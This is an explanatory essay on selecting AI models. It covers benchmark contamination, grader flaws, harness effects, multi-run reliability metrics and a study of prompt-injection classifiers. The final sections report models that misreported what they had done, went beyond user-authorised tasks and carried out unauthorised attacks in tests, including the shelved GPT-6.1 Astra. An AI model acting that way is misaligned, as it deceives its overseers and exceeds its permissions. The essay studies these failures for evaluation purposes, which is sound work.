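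OpenAI also had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions word for word. This proves that they had seen some of the material, but it does not show how much that exposure raised their scores.

Leaked answers do more harm to model selection than a test that rejects every model's patch, because they favour the model that has memorised the most. Suppose model A can solve 75% of new problems and model B 72%, but B has memorised the answers to a fifth of the problems it would otherwise fail. B then scores 77.6%, so a developer who chooses the higher score gets the model that solves fewer new problems.

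OpenAI has a stake in how this benchmark is judged, since Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI's recommended replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The best models had reached 80.3% on the benchmark's 731 public tasks, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests were too lenient and let incomplete patches pass.

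### Patches that maintainers would accept

Even a sound test checks only whether code works, but the people who maintain a project also have to read the code and build on it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by AI models, and published the results in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and said whether they would accept it and, if not, why.

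Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also asked them to review 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was still 24 percentage points below the grader's pass rate, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

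METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests, even after the adjustment. Some of the rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. When METR also counted patches that the maintainers judged more than 80% of the way to acceptance, the models' scores were still about half of what the automatic grader gave them.

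The pass rate was least useful for choosing between the best models. The grader passed Claude Opus 4's patches for 60 of 95 issues, GPT-5's for 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's for 63. But GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than both Claude models, and Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. The three models are another example of candidates with nearly equal clean scores that differ in something the score doesn't measure.

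METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the grader. In a small check, it found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 issues. This finding is compatible with OpenAI's audit, despite the apparent conflict, because a flawed test changes the result only if the patch is otherwise good enough. A sample of 27 also can't rule out a true rate of nearly one in five.

These results don't prove that models can't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after comments. METR also thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model METR tested was Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR found weak evidence that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than pass rates, but the difference was no longer significant when it included only models that had been the best at their release.

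### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives results for the September 2026 model in two harnesses, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

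| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what information they keep available to the model. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations to fit the model's limit. Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

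OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

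Comparisons between models can easily mislead if the harness isn't stated. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. But Astra's figure came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%. Astra still leads by 55 points instead of 92 when both use the Standard harness, but if two models were closer, a mismatch like this could easily lead someone to choose the wrong one.

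OpenAI argues that tests should use the same settings as its customers. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it allows like-for-like comparison between companies. Both approaches are reasonable but suit different buyers. Suppose model A scores 50% in a neutral harness and 80% in its provider's, while model B scores 60% and 70%. A company that will run the model in the provider's software should choose A, and one whose own software treats all models alike should choose B. The developer should therefore test each model in the harness it will run in.

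### Success on every run

Users often need an agent to do the same kind of task correctly every time. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability 0.9 and the runs are independent, it succeeds in all of eight runs with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%. For $T$ tasks, where $p_t$ is the probability of success on task $t$, there are two common ways to score $k$ runs:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right] \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^k$$

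The first is the expected share of tasks on which at least one run succeeds, and the second the share on which every run does. Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on both, as in this invented example:

| Agent | Average of single runs | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
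| B: always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Agent A is better if something can check each result, because the user can try again, but Agent B is better if nobody checks, especially once its users know which tasks not to give it. Evaluators have to run each task more than once to tell the two agents apart.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured such differences for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. They left out 24 other τ-bench tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

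The agents attempted each task five times. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words where they could, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in the hardware. They also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the format of the data, and asked the agents how confident they were.

Agents often solved a task on some attempts but failed it on others, even when they used the newest models. They handled broken tools and changed data formats well, but some were much more sensitive to harmless rewording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates better than before, but on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing the tasks they had failed from those they had solved.

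Rabanser and colleagues combined their measures into one index and found that it had risen only slightly in 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The index is a questionable guide for choosing a model. Its measure of whether outcomes repeat is

$$1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t}\hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t)$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the observed success rate on task $t$. An agent that always succeeds gets 1, but so does an agent that always fails. As with degradation in forecasters, a developer who selects on consistency alone could end up with a useless agent.

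The index's weights also affect the slow trend. Repeatable outcomes make up only a ninth of the index, the same weight as spending similar amounts of time and money on each run. Resistance to tool failures and format changes makes up two ninths, but most models were already near the maximum there, so improvement there could raise the index only slightly. The researchers left out rule violations, such as wrong refunds, which had become markedly rarer in recent models. They treat safety as a separate requirement because an average can hide rare but serious harm. The individual measures are more useful than the total for choosing an agent.

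### Malicious-prompt classifiers tested on new datasets

Agents read emails and web pages written by strangers, some of which contain instructions meant to take control of the agent. Companies therefore use classifiers to detect malicious prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) examines how well such classifiers work on prompts from a new source. Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents and so has an interest in showing that existing tests are inadequate. However, the datasets are public, and Fomin released the code.

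Each prompt goes into a language model, Llama-3.1-8B in the main experiment, and a logistic regression classifier predicts from the model's internal activations whether the prompt is malicious. The 105,000 prompts come from 18 datasets, two of which Fomin merged for testing. The classifier's AUC was 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-domain-out validation, with each dataset as a domain.

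In cross-validation, most of the labels can be predicted from the source of the prompt alone. Of the 17 datasets after the merger, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. Someone who recognises that a prompt comes from a collection of old company emails, for example, can label it harmless without reading the request. The activations contain information about the source, since another logistic regression identified the dataset from them 89% of the time. With features from a sparse autoencoder, which converts the activations into a longer list of more interpretable features, the figure was 97%.

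The size of this leak can be calculated from the datasets' sizes and their shares of malicious prompts. A rule that ignored the text and ranked each prompt only by the malicious share of its dataset would have an AUC of about 0.97. This rule works like ranking X-rays by the hospital's pneumonia rate, and it would score higher than Fomin's classifier did on unfamiliar datasets.

That doesn't prove the classifier relied on the shortcut, and Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts caused the gap. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. A gap of 12.5 points in accuracy also appeared on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. Part of the fall in AUC may occur because the leave-one-out figure pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another.

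Fomin repeated the comparison with three other language models, and the results matter for selection.

| Language model that supplies the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, datasets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |

Llama is last in cross-validation, but on the left-out datasets it nearly matches the best model and scores about seven points more than the next. A developer who had no room for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model would choose a Qwen model based on the cross-validation scores, but Llama based on the left-out scores. The left-out scores are slightly too high for every model, because Fomin used them to choose which layer's activations to read. Nobody has checked whether the model that wins on the left-out datasets also does best on further datasets.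 The averages can also hide large differences between models on individual datasets. On one dataset of attacks on agents, the Llama classifier caught 98.9% of the malicious prompts and the one based on the smaller Qwen model caught none.

Fomin tried seven remedies. The changes below are in average accuracy on left-out datasets, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Train the features so that a second classifier can't identify the dataset from them | +0.4 |
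| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give examples from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, with a milder correction | −0.5 |
| Balance the types of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0 |
| Set 22 suspected shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The second remedy, removing the directions that identify the dataset, failed in the most informative way. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify the dataset must also carry information about whether a prompt is malicious. If the shortcut and the useful signal overlap like this, a developer can't simply delete the shortcut. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, so better versions may exist.

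Leaving out a dataset simulates prompts from a new source, but it doesn't simulate an attacker who adapts to the defence. Fixed sets of attacks also overstate robustness to such attackers. Other researchers showed this by adapting their attacks to get past twelve recent defences.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer of language models also has to decide whether to release any candidate at all. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them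 first.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* cites Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the new model was less prone to "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard. This improvement would raise the model's score on an ordinary benchmark, since an agent that keeps trying completes more tasks. But such an agent may also be more likely to use tools or systems without permission. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between persistence and avoiding unauthorised behaviour.

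OpenAI's decision resembles a selection rule with limits. Let $c(f)$ be a model's capability and $v_j(f)$ the measured rate of unwanted behaviour $j$, such as misreporting its own work. The rule is

$$\max_{f}\ c(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_j(f) \le t_j \ \text{ for every } j$$

where $t_j$ is the highest rate the developer will tolerate. Under an average rule, enough extra capability could make up for any amount of deception, but here it can't. If no new candidate meets the limits, the old model stays in use. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar recommendation when they treat safety measures as hard constraints. The rule is only as good as the tests and the limits, and outsiders can't judge OpenAI's decision without knowing both.

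OpenAI planned to keep the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI said the new version beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work. That result doesn't show whether the problems with GPT-6.1 are gone, because they concerned permission and honest reporting.

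### Whether more capable models are more reliable

These problems may mostly disappear as models improve. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time completes eight out of eight runs 43% of the time, while one that succeeds 99% of the time does so 92% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and less likely to break rules. Larger models were also often less consistent, which seems to count against the idea, but this result may partly reflect how the researchers measured consistency.

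Suppose a weak agent always solves 10% of tasks and always fails the rest, so its consistency is a perfect 1. A stronger agent solves the same 10% every time and another 40% half the time. Its consistency is only 0.6, although it is at least as good on every task. But it succeeds eight times in a row on only about 10.2% of tasks, compared with 10% for the weak agent, so someone who needs eight successes in a row gains almost nothing by using it. Greater capability makes an agent dependable on a task only when it raises the success rate close to 100%.

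Capability is a weaker reason to choose a model when the concern is what an agent will do without permission, although the more capable model seems to have done better in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity exercise in the summer, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. But if the test had 100 cases, for example, Astra's true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

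Mint reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute, using a different test, found Astra *more* likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. The two models rank in opposite orders on the two tests, although both tests are about staying within authorised limits.

GPT-6.1 gave up less easily than its predecessor and was worse at staying within its permissions, which makes it the clearest example of why capability alone isn't enough. More skill should make ordinary mistakes rarer, but developers can't predict from it what an agent will do when the permitted way of finishing a task is blocked, so they have to test that again for every new model.
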